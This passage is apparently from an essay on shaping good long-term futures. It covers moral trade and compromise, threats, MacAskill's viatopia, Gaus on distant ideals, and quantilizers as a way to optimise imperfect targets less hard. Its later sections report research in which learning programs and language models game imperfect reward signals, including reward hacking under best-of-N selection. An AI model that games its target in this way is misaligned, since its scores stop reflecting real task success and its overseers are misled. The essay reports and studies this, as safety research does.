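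The essay therefore puts more hope in moral trade, in which people make exchanges to improve the world. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter, both think the world is better.

Trade works best between people who want different amounts. Suppose two groups share 100 units of resources. One is fully content with a single unit, and the other values each additional unit as much as the last. If the first group takes one unit and the second takes 99, the first has everything it wants and the second has 99 per cent of what it could have had. Similarly, one group could turn the Milky Way into common-sense utopia while total utilitarians used the other 20 billion galaxies. People attached to particular libraries and forests should also be easy to satisfy, since the things they cherish are all on Earth.

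Now suppose both groups have linear views and different targets. Any resources one group uses are unavailable to the other, so their shares always add up to 100 per cent, and an equal division gives each only half of what it wants. They can do better only if some use of resources serves both. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise. If each unit of resources used this way is worth 90 per cent as much to each group as its own favourite use, both can get 90 per cent of what they want. If it is worth only 30 per cent as much, they do better by dividing the resources equally.

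Groups with linear values may seldom find a way to use resources that they all consider good, because the best use on each view is likely to be very specific. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, if no single act of worship can serve both gods. Different schools of hedonists would have the same problem if each wanted its own kind of hedonium.

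How well a linear view does therefore depends mostly on how many resources its supporters start with. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, they would make up about 1 per cent of those competing for the distant galaxies. If all the competitors had equal bargaining power, and no way of using the galaxies suited both the altruists and the others well, the altruists would get about 1 per cent of the value they hoped for. That is much more than one part in 20 billion, but still far from a mostly-great future.

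### Threats, and people who can't bargain

A group can also gain by threatening to do what others hate. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Carrying out even a few threats could ruin a compromise. Suppose someone takes one of the linear group's 99 units and uses it for something that both groups consider terrible. If the linear group thinks a unit of bad is 50 times as bad as a unit of good is good, its total falls from 99 to 98 − 50 = 48. If the contented group counts goods and bads separately, and one unit of each is enough to reach the limit, the value of its future falls from 1 to 1 − 1 = 0. People who refuse to make threats could also lose most of their resources to people who do, even if nobody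 carries one out.

*Convergence and Compromise* concludes that if people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, a mostly-great future is likely only on a narrow class of views. These views put a ceiling on value, subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling, and don't give bads much extra weight. If people could prevent such threats, a mostly-great future would be unlikely only on linear views. These conclusions depend heavily on threats, which the essay doesn't investigate in depth. Researchers publish little about threats because discussing them may make them more likely.

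A compromise also reflects what people with bargaining power want. People now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Chickens can't negotiate, so they benefit only if one of the negotiators cares enough to give something up for them. A majority could ban what a minority values most, and if a few people held all the power, many moral views might have no representative. Compromise therefore protects the variety of things that powerful people want, but gives them no reason to ask whether they want the right things.

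MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some of these arguments, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them further.

### Viatopia

To bargain well, people have to know what they want. For people who don't know yet, MacAskill proposes a different goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is an intermediate stage at which a society is already on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get a good education.

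MacAskill wants to avoid two mistakes. The first is to choose a final destination and head for it, as utopians do, although later generations have usually been appalled by earlier utopias. The second is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough if companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field), because many huge problems would then arrive together and people would need some way to decide which to solve first.

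He provisionally lists what viatopia needs by adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want. A society with almost any aim would benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. To steer well, it should also keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win.

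This protects people against errors in their own list of goods. A society of slaveholders that planned its ideal future in detail might have planned for slavery. If it had kept its options open and listened to argument, it could have changed its mind. But the items on MacAskill's list can conflict. He wants viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. Any institution strong enough to guarantee that stability will rule out some futures, perhaps including good ones. People may also still disagree after reflection, for the reasons that *Convergence and Compromise* gives, and they would then have to bargain.

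### Gaus on distant ideals

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued more generally that a society pursuing a distant ideal will often have to give up improvements close at hand. Gaus (2018) illustrates this with a society that makes four kinds of decision, about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, to officials or to a vote, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements.

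At present, officials decide on public goods and the market decides everything else. A democratic socialist gives this arrangement 50 points for justice. Her ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts the other three decisions to a vote. A vote on public goods would be a step towards it, but while the market still sets incomes, rich people might control the vote, which would lower justice to 40. Letting officials set incomes might raise justice to 60, but it would give power to experts, moving the society away from her ideal of self-government. She has to choose between a more just society and one that is closer to her ideal.

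Suppose she can have a score of 60 for certain, or go down to 40 and then either reach 100 or stay at 40. If p is the chance of success, the second option has an expected score of 40 + 60p, which is more than 60 only if p is above one third. Gaus doubts that she could estimate either p or the 100 with any confidence, because nobody has lived in a society like her ideal. He thinks people will almost certainly revise their view of an ideal as they get closer to it.

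The conflict arises because institutions affect one another. If each contributed its own amount of justice regardless of the rest, every step towards the ideal would be an improvement. Gaus is more certain that the conflict will occur when there are more institutions and they interact more. Some of his critics reply that people can often improve their society now and move towards the ideal at the same time, and that they work out what full justice requires by dealing with the injustices around them. That is plausible for many reforms, but it doesn't help the socialist in his example, because the step that improves her society now takes it further from her ideal.

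A reader put a similar worry to Moorhouse in the 2026 discussion. The series on better futures compares humanity to an expedition sailing for a small island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship in a sea with better and worse regions. He asked why we shouldn't improve the ship and look for a very good region that is easier to reach, since the series presents reaching the island as doubtful.

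Moorhouse agreed that comparing a great future to an island can mislead, because the voyage may go well or badly whether or not the ship arrives. He also accepted that the plan with the best chance of a great future may be a bad one, such as giving one person all the power and hoping that this person chooses well. He defended trying to make great futures more likely, but only as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and added that the plan with the highest expected value may still not be the right one. He hopes that aiming for great futures and making gradual improvements will lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing concentrations of power.

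The reader then recommended Gaus's book, which gives a reason to doubt that hope. Power works well as Moorhouse's example because concentrating it looks bad on either approach, but the approaches will conflict in other cases. MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow down and become wiser and safer first. Slowing down would mean a longer wait for cures for people who are ill now. Viatopia is closer than a final ideal and easier to describe, so people can judge it with more confidence, but reaching it may still mean giving up improvements close at hand.

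MacAskill left most of the detail for later essays. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that the characters companies give their AI systems will affect how concentrated power becomes and how people begin to reflect on big decisions. One reader of *Viatopia* thought competitive markets, with taxes on harm to third parties, might be enough. Economists have shown that such markets can be efficient, but they respond to what people can pay for, so they would represent chickens no better than a bargain would.

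### Quantilizers

A society that doesn't yet know what future to aim for still has to act, and its targets will be imperfect. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage from pursuing such targets. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she set out in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her quantilizer starts with ordinary options, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely a person is to do them. It ranks them by their score on the target and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

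Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for making money on the stock market, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The plan with the highest score would also crash the market, doing 1,000 points of harm that the target doesn't measure. The other plans are harmless.

| Pick at random from | Average score | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 50 | 0.1% | 1 | 49 |
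| The top 100 | 95 | 1% | 10 | 85 |
| The top 10 | 99.5 | 10% | 100 | −0.5 |
| The top plan only | 100 | 100% | 1,000 | −900 |

Picking from the top tenth makes each plan at most ten times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times the ordinary level, or 1/q times when picking from the top fraction q. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous. An ordinary satisficer that accepts any plan scoring at least 90 has no such limit, because it may choose the crash every time.

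The guarantee limits harm only relative to ordinary behaviour. If people routinely do serious harm without noticing, as they may with farmed animals, ten times the ordinary level could be catastrophic. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. A machine that picks from the top tenth three times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it would be under ordinary behaviour. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate what to do, but it still relies on assumptions about how the harm arises.

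*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that lowering q seems to improve performance until, perhaps suddenly, something goes badly wrong. Someone who saw only the scores in the table would be pleased to move from the top 100 plans to the top 10. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey worked out when quantilization is the best choice. If whatever the target ignores can only make things worse, no other method guarantees a better result. If the hidden losses are small and limited, maximising may be better. If an action could have hidden effects of any size, good or bad, only imitating ordinary behaviour is safe. Carey thinks the last case fits a machine with a fully general task, because its actions could affect the whole future.

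### Later work on optimising less hard

Researchers have tested quantilizers mostly in very simple settings. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a program moved around a grid with up to four squares whose true reward was 0.9 and one whose reward registered as 1 but was really 0. A standard learning program got stuck on the worthless square. A quantilizing program registered about as much reward and earned far more true reward, though its results varied much more. *Quantilization*, a reference article last edited in 2024, still describes the method as a theoretical tool more than a practical design. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) instead describes a machine that aims for results within a chosen range and doesn't try to exceed it.

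In a close relative of the quantilizer that is already in use, a language model writes N answers to a question, and a second program scores them and picks the highest. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the model alone, so a small N limits expected harm much as a large q does. As N grows, the chosen answer is more often one that the second program has overrated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting points from answers that are unlike the model's usual ones. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a gentler rule on models that control robots, choosing at random among 75 candidates but favouring those with high scores. This helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both finishing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

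Developers also train models with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail if the target has heavy-tailed errors. A model may then reach an enormous score while doing no more good than before. The scoring programs they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which weaker penalties lead to better results. Staying close to ordinary behaviour doesn't help if the target is already wrong about that behaviour. In a small calculated example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a method that limited how far behaviour could change still cut the true value from about 0.31 to 0.04.

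### Whether "less optimised" means "worse"

Carlsmith asks how anyone could want a less optimised future, when that seems to be "just another word for 'worse'". He sets aside moral uncertainty, but the answer depends on uncertainty. The plan that crashes the market is the most optimised in the table by the target's standard, but picking from the top 100 plans is far better by the standard people care about.

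Someone who picks from the top 100 can therefore agree that a better outcome is always preferable. She differs from Slote's hero, who knows that a fortune would be better for him but doesn't want it. If she learned which plan was flawed, she would cross it off and choose the best of the rest, which scores 99.9. She gives up almost 5 points only because she doesn't know which plan to avoid.

Uncertainty about a target doesn't always justify restraint, because Goodhart's law has a benign form in which maximizing an imperfect target still gives good results. Someone who wants to hold back needs some reason to think that the target's worst errors are among the outcomes it scores highest. If the target is pleasure, a pluralist has such a reason in hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, because it would score highest while lacking the other goods she values. A hedonist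 who thinks she might be wrong can give the same reason, but one who is certain of her view can't.

Restraint also sacrifices a lot of value if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. On a fussy view, fewer than 1 per cent of the futures people would reach without special effort are mostly great. Even if someone could rank those futures perfectly, picking one at random from the top tenth would give less than a 10 per cent chance of a mostly great future. If the best futures are unlike anything people would ordinarily bring about, a quantilizer will hardly ever choose them.

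People lose less from a choice they can revisit. A society that leaves most galaxies empty while it argues about hedonium loses the good those galaxies could have held in the meantime, but it can still fill them later if they remain within reach. If it fills them with hedonium first, there may be nobody left who wants to reconsider.
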